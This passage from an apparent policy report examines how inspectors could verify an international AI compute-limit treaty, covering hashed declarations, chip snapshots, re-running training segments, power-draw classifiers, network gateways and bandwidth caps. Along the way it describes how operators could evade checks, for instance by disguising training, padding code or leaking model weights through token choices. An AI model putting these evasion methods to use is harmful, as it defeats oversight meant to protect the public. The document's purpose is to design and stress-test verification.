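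Much of this is secret, so operators could begin by submitting hashes instead of files. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. If an operator submits the hash of its training data in March and shows inspectors a cleaned-up dataset in June, the hashes won't match. But a matching hash doesn't prove that the operator trained on that data.

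### A filled-in declaration

Suppose the French company from the earlier example has finished its run of about 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100s. Its declaration might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use to inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | FR-017-0042 | Links reports from different sites and dates |
| Purpose | Pre-training a language model with 8 billion parameters | Shows which limit applies |
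| Chips used | 1,000 H100s, with a list of serial numbers | Can be compared with the register |
| Start and end | 3 March 08:00 to 9 March 04:00 | Gives 140,000 chip-hours |
| Interruptions | Three machine failures, 52 minutes in total | Explains lost time |
| FLOP | 4.99 × 10^23, in 8-bit arithmetic | Can be compared with the limit |
| Parent model | None (random starting parameters) | Shows whether earlier training counts too |
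| Code hash | 7c1e…90ab | Fixes the training program and its settings |
| Data hash | e04d…3b77, for 10.4 trillion tokens | Fixes the data and their order |
| Checkpoint hashes | 1,000, one per 10.4 billion tokens | Give starting points for re-running |

An inspector can check some of this with simple arithmetic. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training would take 4.99 × 10^23 FLOP, and the chip-hours imply a plausible utilisation of 50%. The company also has to keep the files it hashed. Each checkpoint of this model is roughly 100 gigabytes, so all 1,000 would need about 100 terabytes.

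Software can already produce a record like this for small jobs. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that trains a model and signs hashes of the files involved, so that an outsider can detect later changes. The prototype handles only tabular and image data.

A declaration for inference would instead give the model's hash, hashes of the prompts and answers, and the number of tokens. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the prompts and answers adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model.

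### Are the declarations accurate and complete?

Baker and colleagues distinguish two things inspectors need to confirm. Declarations must be accurate, meaning the operator did the declared work, and complete, meaning they leave out no large use of the registered chips.

If an operator doesn't report a training run, inspectors have no declaration to check, so they have to look for the run among the unexplained chip-hours. Operators need to account for every chip-hour, even when the chip was idle or broken, because "idle" is an obvious label for hours spent on a secret run.

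Real outages make falsely reported ones harder to detect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have more than 4,000 in a quarter. A false three-hour outage, long enough for that cluster to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, might not stand out among them.

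Baker and colleagues suggest counting active chip-hours with electricity meters on each server's supply. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a finer electrical measurement on an NVIDIA H200. Registered chips may also do work unrelated to AI, such as climate modelling. Inspectors can check a simulation by re-running it between two saved states, much as they would check training.

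Inefficient operators are a problem even when they are honest. If the French company had achieved only 35% utilisation, the same run would have taken 200,000 chip-hours. Inspectors who assumed a competent operator could reach 50% would accept 140,000 of them, leaving 60,000 unexplained, which is enough for another 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest the inspectorate could help such operators become more efficient, possibly with financial compensation.

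A dishonest operator could inflate its declarations to cover a secret run. It might claim the same inference job twice, or submit code full of calculations that it never performed. Baker and colleagues would look for near-duplicate jobs, examine the code for unnecessary calculations, and require some intermediate results to match when the code is re-run. They consider padded code the hardest to detect.

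### Snapshots saved by the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes having the chips keep evidence of training, including runs that the operator didn't declare. (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model from DeepMind.) The scheme would work as follows:

1. At random times, a chip's firmware pauses it and copies the model parameters in its memory to the operator's storage.
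2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy and saves it where the operator can't alter it.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator produces the copied parameters and a training record that explains them, with the data, settings and checkpoints.
5. Inspectors test whether the record is genuine and whether the run was legal.

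Snapshots have to happen at random times, because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless parameters just before each one. An operator that ran an undeclared job would have to reveal the job or forge a record for it.

Inspectors can check just a sample of chips, because a large run uses many of them. Suppose each chip in a cluster of 100,000 H100s saves a snapshot every ten days on average. By Shavit's formula, about 7,600 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP within 30 days of its end. Shavit expects an inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about eight inspectors. Catching a run of 10^24 FLOP with the same probability would take twice as many inspections.

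At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, monitoring ten million faster chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would take about ten times as many.

Shavit's scheme is a high-level design rather than a working system. It assumes that chips run only approved firmware and that physical tampering leaves visible damage. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Shavit knows of no simple way for firmware to distinguish training from other heavy computation, so some chips would have to remain exempt. The scheme can't rule out a secret training run on those chips.

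### Re-running parts of a training run

Inspectors can test a training record by loading one checkpoint, training on the declared data for that segment and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, and the results wouldn't match exactly even if the operator had reported the run accurately. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a different order of addition gives slightly different totals. These differences grow over millions of training steps.

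*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) therefore warns that a different hash after re-running a full training process proves nothing. Short segments are much more reliable. According to *SciCheck* (2026), a few steps from an agreed starting point, using agreed data, are reproducible apart from rounding differences. Inspectors can measure the difference in relation to how far training moved the parameters:

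error = distance between the re-run and recorded results ÷ average distance of the two results from the starting checkpoint

An error of 0.02 means the results differ by 2% of the distance the parameters moved during the segment. Inspectors have to set a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding but too narrow for a different dataset to pass.

Setting that tolerance is harder when developers have tuned their software for speed. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact re-running as difficult in such systems and instead compares gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for the parameters. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick tests of a model's behaviour with occasional re-running, and reports little extra work for the developer when training language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Liu and Sharma designed the method to check scientific claims, so developers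 might adopt it for their own reasons, which is encouraging for treaty inspectors.

A successful re-run shows that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but the code may not do what the operator claims. Baker and colleagues describe a program that appears to train a model but actually copies in finished parameters hidden in the data. Re-running it would reproduce the declared checkpoints every time. Inspectors could prevent this by supplying the basic training loop themselves and checking the few parts that the operator adds.

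### How many segments should inspectors re-run?

If a fraction *f* of segments is false and inspectors re-run *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of segments are false and inspectors re-run 300, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. That may be enough to deter a state that would cheat only if it expected to escape detection.

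The formula assumes that each choice is independent and that the operator can't predict it, so the operator must submit its hashes before learning which segments inspectors will choose. If inspectors choose at random from all the segments, it doesn't matter whether the false ones are close together. But if they chose three random days and re-ran 100 segments from each, they would effectively have made only three independent choices. If all the false segments fell on one day in a hundred, the chance of finding them would be about 3%.

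The calculation also assumes that every false segment fails when inspectors re-run it and every genuine one passes. If a false segment fails only half the time, 300 re-runs give a 78% chance of detection, and inspectors need about 600 to restore a 95% chance. If 1% of genuine segments fail because of rounding, 300 re-runs produce about three false alarms, so a single failure is no longer good evidence of cheating.

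Sampling a single run with few checkpoints takes a large share of the run's compute. The French company's run has 1,000 segments, so re-running 300 would take 30% of the original compute. Inspectors could use a much smaller share by sampling across a whole cluster. On 100,000 H100s, a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP would take up about 0.13% of a quarter's chip-hours. If the operator hid it under false declarations, inspectors would need about 2,300 re-runs for a 95% chance of finding it. At 140 chip-hours each, as in the French example, these would use only 0.15% of the quarter's chip-hours.

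However, random re-runs can easily miss a false join between two genuine runs. An operator could train secretly, save the model and present its later checkpoints as the continuation of a different, legal run. Only the segment at the join would be false. Re-running 300 of the 30,000 segments would have a 1% chance of catching it, so inspectors also need tests that take little enough compute to apply to every segment.

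### Tests of the training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed tests of this kind in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Under their method, the developer calculates a seed from the hash of the whole dataset. The seed is a number that fixes the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing even one character of the dataset would change the seed, which makes it very difficult to invent a second dataset afterwards that would lead to the same model.

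The other main test relies on memorisation. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. If the declared data is correct, the effect should be strongest at the checkpoint immediately after the segment that contained the text. Inspectors can test 1% of the data in each segment. Together with the seed check, this requires about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training.

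Choi and colleagues tried to fool their own tests. When they joined two training runs of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the parameters changed abruptly at the join and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data. Secretly added data was harder to detect. The memorisation test missed it because inspectors can't test for text they don't know about. An unusually large change in the parameters revealed the extra data, and re-running the segment confirmed it. Adding a modest amount of data to only a few segments would still escape detection.

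The results are promising but come from small models, the largest with a billion parameters. The paper's own GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, roughly 1/1,500 of the MIRI reporting threshold. The tests are also heuristics, so passing them doesn't prove mathematically that the data is correct, and they don't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new data as it trains. Cryptographic proofs of training could offer stronger guarantees, but *OVIG* describes them as computationally demanding and hard to use at scale.

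### Recording what enters and leaves

A secret training run is usually of little use unless the model or its answers can leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a gateway device on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. The device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to inspectors, while the operator stores the data. Later, inspectors can choose any hash and require the operator to show, inside a secure facility, which declared workload produced the matching data.

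The gateway also overwrites spare fields in network messages and releases the messages on a fixed schedule, because an operator could hide information in the fields or the timing. Optical splitters give both sides a copy of the signals, so neither has to trust the other's processor. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would find at least one false record 96% of the time, according to the sampling formula.

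Operators could still hide information in a model's answers. When inspectors re-run inference, rounding leaves some doubt about which token the model should have chosen, and an operator can encode a message in that choice. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second. An operator who controlled every answer could send out a 70-billion-parameter model, stored in 16-bit numbers, in under eight hours. Software that gives identical results every time would greatly reduce the leak.

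Even a perfect gateway would only make the results of secret training harder to remove from the building. It would not stop the training itself, and the operator might need just a short message from the hidden model. The design also assumes information has no other way out, such as a radio transmitter. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated parts of the gateway in software but have not yet built a hardware version. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

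### Joining reports from several sites

Operators could also split a prohibited run into parts that each look legal. If 112 operators each performed 9 × 10^21 FLOP of one run, together they would exceed the MIRI ceiling, but none would reach the reporting threshold. Shavit notes that a government could force several companies to cooperate in this way, and suggests that international inspectors treat all operators as one large operator when choosing chips to inspect. Pooling operators this way requires many more inspections, so it probably works only for the largest runs.

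The opposite mistake is to count the same work twice. If a cloud company and its customer both declare a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, adding their reports gives 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would look like a violation.

The inspectorate could avoid both mistakes by counting chip-hours by cluster and FLOP by run. It would give each run an identifier before training starts. Every site would declare its own chips and its share of the FLOP under that identifier, and one lead operator would declare the total.

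Suppose sites in France and Germany each declare 100,000 H100-hours for the same run, and a site in Spain declares 50,000. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, their shares add up to 8.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which should match the lead operator's total. If the Spanish site declared nothing, the shares would fall short of that total, and 50,000 of the site's chip-hours would be unexplained.

An operator might instead give its share a different identifier and claim that it was a separate run. Inspectors could expose this by re-running a segment with only the data that site declared. Sites that train one model together regularly combine their changes to the parameters, so each site's checkpoints also reflect data used elsewhere, and the re-run's result wouldn't match the site's checkpoint. Traffic records could also help, because the same data would leave one site and enter another.

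Operators can also split a run over time, with one training a model for a while and then passing it to another, who declares a new run. Shavit would require every run to start from random parameters that inspectors can reproduce from a short seed. That rule is too strict for fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model. For those runs, the operator would need to declare the parent model, and the hash of its final checkpoint should match the hash of the new run's starting point. Inspectors could then trace the model back to a random start, or to a model that existed before the agreement, and add up the FLOP from each run in the chain.

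Adding up totals can still count shared work twice. Suppose two sites start with the same model, trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and each trains a copy with another 5 × 10^22 FLOP. They then average the two copies' parameters to make a single model. Adding the two histories gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the ceiling. Counting the compute under each run identifier only once gives the correct total of 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

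Ansari describes a proposed security processor for AI chips that would automatically track FLOP and prevent double counting. Until chips have something like it, inspectors would need a central database of run identifiers, chip-hours and hashes from every participating country. If each government kept its own database and shared only yearly totals, nobody could tell whether two runs in different countries, each under the compute limit, were parts of a single run that exceeded it.

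## Can inspectors tell training from inference?

Hashes and re-running test the work that an operator has declared. If an operator trains a model and declares the hours as inference, inspectors could also try to recognise the training from physical measurements of the chips. Four experiments from 2026 suggest that this is fairly easy when the operator doesn't try to hide the training, and usually possible when it does. But three of them used at most eight chips at a time, and the fourth used simulated data. Governments could instead make the hardware bad at training, mainly by slowing the links between chips.

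### Why the two look different

Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the chips calculate the gradients, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Chips working on the same model then exchange their gradients, and a program called the optimizer uses them to update the parameters.

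This cycle shows up in the power supply because chips draw the most power during the two passes and less while they exchange gradients. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put the drop at about 30% in a large cluster and the cycle at about a second. Some cycles take longer, such as the 6.2 seconds that Scher and Thiergart calculate for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

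Inference needs only the forward pass. A server first processes the user's prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Requests arrive at irregular times, and the server adds new ones to its batch and drops finished ones at every step, so its power draw fluctuates without a steady rhythm. Inference also sends far less data between distant chips, because prompts and answers are much smaller than gradients.

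Because of the backward pass, training on a token takes about three times as much energy as reading it during inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that an operator can shift this energy use around but can't avoid it. That seems right, but neither a high energy total nor a high FLOP total proves training, because the operator could claim to have read three times as many tokens instead. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) discusses re-running the declared work to measure how much energy it uses, but that depends on the chip, its firmware and its cooling, all of which may differ at the monitored site.

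### Readings from inside the chip

NVIDIA chips already report their power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-centre chip. The chips trained a model in 867 of the runs and ran inference in 352. In the other 185, they ran other work, such as physics simulation or cryptocurrency mining, or were idle.

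Rahman and Tajdari then built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, and tested it on runs outside those examples. It labelled 98.2% of the recordings correctly and misclassified 3.06% of the non-training work as training. They present these figures as results for undisguised work, but the figures cover 1,396 runs, so they must include most of the 421 in which training was disguised. On undisguised work alone, they report 100% accuracy, or 97.6% for types of work missing from the examples.

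The classifier also worked on NVIDIA chips it had not seen before. When it learned from examples on eight of the chip models, its accuracy on the ninth was at least 99.4%. Inspectors might therefore not need new examples each time NVIDIA releases a chip. A classifier that had learned from a single consumer chip did much worse, often scoring below 50% on data-centre chips. The experiment included only NVIDIA chips, so an inspectorate would have to repeat it for chips from Google, Huawei and other makers.

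An error rate of 3% is high for continuous monitoring. If the classifier gave a separate verdict every 30 seconds, a chip running only inference would cause about 90 false alarms a day. Combining the verdicts over several hours would help if the errors were random, but not if some lawful workload regularly resembled training. Inspectors could also make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more training.

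### A probe on the power cable

Inspectors could clamp a current probe around a chip's power cable instead of relying on the chip's own readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test of this method on one NVIDIA H200, taking 10 million samples a second. The test produced 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data.

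The optimizer update was the most recognisable part of training. During an update, the chip mostly waits for memory, so the current briefly becomes quieter, which rarely happens during inference. Recording only one sample in 256 hardly reduced accuracy, which suggests that much cheaper equipment would be enough. However, Gargiulo and Kulp arranged the work so that every training recording contained a complete update. A five-second recording of a run like Llama's, with 6.2 seconds between updates, could miss the update.

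The classifiers in both experiments learned from examples of training, so they might fail on a kind of training missing from those examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests an alternative that Scher and Thiergart had suggested. Inspectors record the chip's supply current while it does only the work its operator has declared. A detector fitted to these recordings flags any current that looks different, whether or not it resembles known training.

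The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from a single H200 and a small model of 168 million parameters. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. Over a separate day, it caught all 188 short training episodes hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These are the best results of the four experiments, but they depend on the reference recordings. When the recordings left out the chip's idle time, the detector raised an alarm during almost all of it, which inspectors would quickly notice and correct. A different gap in the recordings was worse because the detector appeared to be working perfectly. It was fitted only to decode, with its alarm threshold set using both decode and idle time, and it missed all 188 episodes while raising no false alarms.

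Inspectors can catch this mistake by running some known training on the chip. The working detector flagged all of it, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. But if an operator corrupts the reference recordings, the detector may still pass that test and miss other training. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recordings closely, with enough access to the code to know what the chip is running. They would also need new recordings whenever the operator declared a new kind of work.

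### A meter for the whole building

A large site has far fewer power supply lines than chips, so metering the building would be much cheaper than fitting a probe to every chip. Kimpson and colleagues tested building-level metering with simulated power data, because companies keep measurements from real sites secret. They compared a data centre whose main job was training with one whose main job was inference. Both also ran a few smaller training and fine-tuning jobs in the background.

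Their detector looks for the rhythm of training in five minutes of meter readings. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency often fails. The detector splits the readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then finds the path from frame to frame with the best score:

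score = average strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency

A training run produces a strong oscillation whose frequency changes slowly, so a path that follows this frequency over time scores well. Inference produces fluctuations spread over many frequencies, so any path through them scores poorly. Engineers first developed the technique for sonar. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught every training run with a steady frequency and 96% of those whose frequency drifted most. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

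The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Billing meters usually record a total every 15 or 30 minutes, so inspectors would have to install their own meters.

For their simulation, Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own model of inference power, which they have not compared with real measurements. Some lawful work has a regular rhythm too, such as processing a long queue of documents in equal batches. Many sites would also be allowed to do fine-tuning, which produces a similar signal, so inspectors would need to know how mixed workloads count towards the limit. The detector does not search frequencies low enough to find Llama's 6.2-second cycle, although inspectors could extend the search by using longer frames.

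The size of the hidden run also matters. In most of the tests, the main job drew 90% of the power used for AI, but the detector also caught every run that drew 20%, the smallest share tested. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a prohibited run on 1,000 of them would draw about 1% of that power and could pass the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Meters on individual rows of machines would help here too.

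### Deliberate disguise

Earlier classifiers had identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested them against operators who disguised their work, according to Ansari. All four 2026 experiments included such tests.

| Experiment | Disguised training detected | Hardest disguise | Measured cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 95.2% on average, for disguises missing from the examples | 43–87% | — |
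| Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% for three disguises out of four | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Training 28–69% slower |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 95% of five-minute recordings in 43 of 46 settings | 27% of five-minute recordings, but 87% of runs within a day | 93–267% more compute for the same result |
| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | At least 99.9% of five-second stretches | All 188 hidden episodes caught | — |

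Rahman and Tajdari's lowest rates come from disguises designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Including these brings their average down to 92.2%. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught every case. An inspectorate would therefore benefit from keeping its detectors secret and updating them often. The extra rule in the second row is promising but needs testing on more inference, because Gargiulo and Kulp set it so that none of their own inference recordings would trigger it.

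The slowdown would probably deter a company but not a determined state. Training that is 28% to 69% slower takes 1.4 to 3.3 times as long, so a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s would take 16 to 38 days instead of 12. The figures in the third row come from a very small language model. The lower one fell from 93% to 81% when Kimpson and colleagues tuned the training settings to suit the disguise.

Disguised training is most worrying on large clusters when the compute limit is low. On 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 2.8 hours, or about 5.4 hours with 93% more compute. In the simulation, inspectors detected 44% of these disguised runs within an hour and 75% within six, so roughly a quarter would finish unnoticed. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take months, but time beyond the first day would help inspectors little. Nearly all of the 13% of runs that went undetected for a full day gave so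 little evidence that the same test would never have flagged them.

### From one chip to a cluster

Training on thousands of chips is probably easier to recognise than training on one. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, because the traffic between the chips gave the classifier more information. The rhythm of training should also be clearer in a large run, because all the chips pause together. Kimpson and colleagues found that this rhythm changed the power draw of a single A100, an older NVIDIA chip, by only about 0.4%. Across 10,000 chips, a synchronised signal grows 10,000-fold, while unrelated fluctuations grow only about 100-fold.

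However, false alarms grow with the number of sensors. If 100,000 chips each had a probe that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. The rate is uncertain because it is estimated from a single alarm. Inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many linked chips at once, and agree in advance on what to do about them.

Monitoring a sample of chips would cost less. A prohibited run would need 130 H100s to pass 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to monitor about 2,300 chosen at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 130. But the operator could easily see a probe on a power cable and use other chips for the prohibited run. Sampling would work only if inspectors moved the probes without warning or put a sealed box on every machine so that the operator couldn't tell which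 boxes held probes.

The three kinds of sensor also differ in how much they rely on the operator's honesty. An operator could falsify the chip's built-in readings, such as its FLOP counts, so Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the chip protects its readings, signs them before sending, and runs unaltered monitoring software. Existing chips don't meet all these conditions. As a partial check, inspectors could compare the reported power with readings from an outside meter, as Rahman and Tajdari did for 49 workloads on a desktop computer.

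Inspectors can own a current probe, but they need access to the machines to install it and probably have to stay on site to guard it. A building meter needs less access, but the operator controls everything behind it, including any equipment that evens out the site's load to protect the grid. That equipment could remove the rhythm in the power draw before it reached the meter, so inspectors would want another meter closer to the chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timing and memory measurements that need no trusted hardware but don't offer cryptographic guarantees.

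Current evidence seems strong enough to use these sensors to decide which declarations to investigate, but it is too weak to serve as the only proof that a large cluster never trained a model. The most useful next experiment would be to measure a real cluster with an outside meter while its operator tries to hide training. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many chips with an outside meter but don't yet have the equipment.

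### Slowing the links between chips

A large training run needs many chips to exchange gradients quickly, whereas a model can answer questions on a small group of chips that exchange only text with the outside world. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of 128 chips. Links within a group would stay fast, and links between groups would become very slow. Their example uses Llama 3.1 405B, with two bytes for each gradient and 17 bits for each token:

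training traffic = 405 billion gradients × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

inference traffic = 40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits ≈ 85 kilobytes per second

Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. But researchers have found that training can use much less communication if each group works alone for many steps and compresses what it sends. Scher and Thiergart assume that these methods could cut the traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, or 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), in each direction, to make even this kind of training about 100 times slower.

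That is only about 50% more than inference needs in their example, so there is little room to lower the limit if training methods improve again. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), for example, reduces the time groups spend waiting for one another on slow links, with results comparable or close to those of the method it builds on. Compressing the text could create more room, because Scher and Thiergart think tokens could take less than one bit each. They also consider splitting a model's layers between groups, which needs less bandwidth than exchanging all the gradients. They estimate that, under the limit, training this way would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual training.

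Slow links between groups don't prevent training within one. By the earlier formula, 128 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 91 days and the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 in nine days. Reaching 10^27 would take about 250 years. The proposal therefore suits a high ceiling much better than the MIRI draft's. Smaller groups would take longer, but they would also serve large models less efficiently. For example, Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit on eight H100s in 16-bit numbers.

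If inspectors set the bandwidth limit well, it would have little effect on permitted text services. However, loading the Llama model into a group at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would let operators switch on a fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Images and video are harder to accommodate. A one-megabyte picture would take eight seconds to leave the group, and no other user could receive anything during that time. Some groups might have to handle only text, and others might use faster links under closer supervision.

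Scher and Thiergart think this system could be ready in less than two years. Inspectors would need cameras and regular visits to check that nobody had added a cable, and possibly metal enclosures to block radio signals. Operators could easily restore the fast links. This would make the limit easy to lift if large training runs became safe, but it would also give other governments little warning if a country left the agreement and restored its links.

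### Do newer inference systems need fast links too?

In their 2024 example, Scher and Thiergart could treat inference as little more than text going in and out. Large services now often process the prompt (prefill) on one set of chips and generate the reply (decode) on another, because prefill mostly needs fast arithmetic and decode mostly needs fast memory. The first set has to send the second a cache, a stored record of the prompt that the model uses to generate each token. According to *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), this traffic keeps most such systems inside one data centre with very fast links.

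The caches are far larger than the text. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) gives 1.3 gigabytes for a 4,000-token prompt to Llama 3 70B and 0.27 gigabytes for one to DeepSeek-V3. At the proposed limit of 1 Mb/s, the first would take almost three hours to send and the second 36 minutes. *Lynx* (2026) describes a 23.5-gigabyte cache that takes about two seconds to send over a 100 Gb/s link, long enough to delay the answer. At 1 Mb/s, it would take more than two days.

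These systems can still work if both sets of chips are in the same 128-chip group. The limit becomes a problem when an operator wants to divide the work among more chips, keep old caches in a separate storage system, or use different kinds of chip for the two stages. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) examines the last case, using A100s for prefill and Groq's inference chips for decode. Over a 25 Gb/s link, this saves at least 2 milliseconds per prompt token, and sending the cache takes at most 0.21 milliseconds per token. At 1 Mb/s, sending it would take about five seconds per token, which is too slow to be useful.

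Newer models may have smaller caches, but longer prompts and more simultaneous users increase the traffic again. Operators would probably ask for larger groups. A group of 1,000 H100s would suit many of these services, but it could also reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Negotiators would have to choose between less efficient inference and more monitoring inside each group.

### Limits on speed and precision

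Slowing the chips is a cruder method because it also slows lawful work. If 1,000 H100s ran at a fifth of their normal speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 58 days instead of 12, but an inference service might need up to five times as many chips to handle the same load. Limiting only arithmetic speed would slow decode, the stage that generates the answer, less than training, because decode depends mainly on memory speed. Users with long prompts would still wait longer for an answer to begin.

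Permanent limits also prevent people from using the chips for anything more demanding later. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes controls in the chip that slow it only when necessary. Rahman and Tajdari suggest connecting such controls to a classifier, so that chips would slow automatically when they appeared to be training. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, the system would also regularly slow lawful services.

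Limiting chips to low-precision arithmetic once looked more promising, because inference worked well with short number formats and training needed longer ones. NVIDIA has since weakened that distinction by training a model mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, although some layers still used 16-bit arithmetic. Removing 16-bit arithmetic from a chip would therefore make training harder, but it would also affect inference services that use it, and better training methods could make the restriction useless.

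Chip makers could design chips only for inference. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to four years, and the millions of existing chips would still need monitoring or replacement. Inference-only chips could still generate training data for a model that other chips then train. They warn that generating this data might one day account for most of the compute behind a new model, in which case neither slow links nor sensors that detect training would restrict most of that compute.

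Slow links and sensors could work well together. If each group of 128 chips is effectively cut off from the others, a hidden training run has to fit inside one group, which is much closer to the scale that Rahman and Tajdari tested. Inspectors would need sensors in every group, because a building meter at a site with 100,000 chips would hardly register a run on 128 of them.

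## How would fine-tuning and reinforcement learning be counted?

Even if sensors could always distinguish training from inference, inspectors would still have to decide which inference counts towards a training limit. Developers now use a lot of inference to make models. A model generates many answers, and the developer then trains on the good ones. A rule that counts only the compute used to update parameters would miss much of this work, while a rule that counts all inference would also apply the limit to ordinary customer services.

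### What the MIRI definitions cover

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. They explicitly include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings. Prompting doesn't count because it doesn't change the parameters.

The table applies the definitions to six kinds of work. The last column includes some details that Article IV doesn't require but that inspectors would need to calculate a total.

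| Work | Training run? | Post-training? | What the operator would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune (below 10^22 FLOP) | Yes | Yes | Nothing under Article IV; parent model and chip-hours if the inspectorate wants declarations |
| Large fine-tune of an existing open model | Yes | Yes, banned above 10^23 FLOP | Code, data and estimated FLOP before the start; parent model |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Usually | The same, plus the number of answers generated and the number trained on |
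| Generating data for later training | No | No | Generating model, tokens generated and kept, and the run that uses them |
| Distillation (training one model on another's answers) | Yes for the model that learns, no for the one that answers | Only if the learning model already existed | Both models and the source of the answers |
| Research experiment | Yes, if it changes parameters | Depends on the starting model | Nothing below 10^22 FLOP, unless it is part of a large search |

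Small fine-tunes matter mainly in bulk. On a model with 70 billion parameters, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train on about 24 billion tokens, far more than most customers need. A cloud company that ran 3,000 jobs of 4 × 10^19 FLOP each in a quarter would use 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in total, or about 34,000 H100-hours. It could declare them all in one entry, as long as the entry listed the parent models and the largest job, so that the company couldn't conceal a big run among the small ones.

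An operator doing a large fine-tune of an existing model would mainly be tempted to misstate the starting point. A model trained from random parameters may use up to 10^24 FLOP, but further training of a model from before the agreement may use only a tenth of that. An operator could therefore use ten times as much compute by passing off a descendant of an old model as a new one. The definition of pre-training also includes reinforcement learning done before any adaptation to a particular task, so developers of new models could argue about whether their reinforcement learning counts as pre-training.

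### A reinforcement-learning example

By the earlier rules, generating a token takes two FLOP per parameter and training on it takes six. Suppose a developer has a model write eight answers of equal length to each question, scores them and trains on the best one. For every token in the chosen answer, generation takes 16 FLOP per parameter and training takes six, so about 73% of the compute is inference.

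If the developer generates *k* answers for each one it trains on:

share of compute spent on generation = k ÷ (k + 3)

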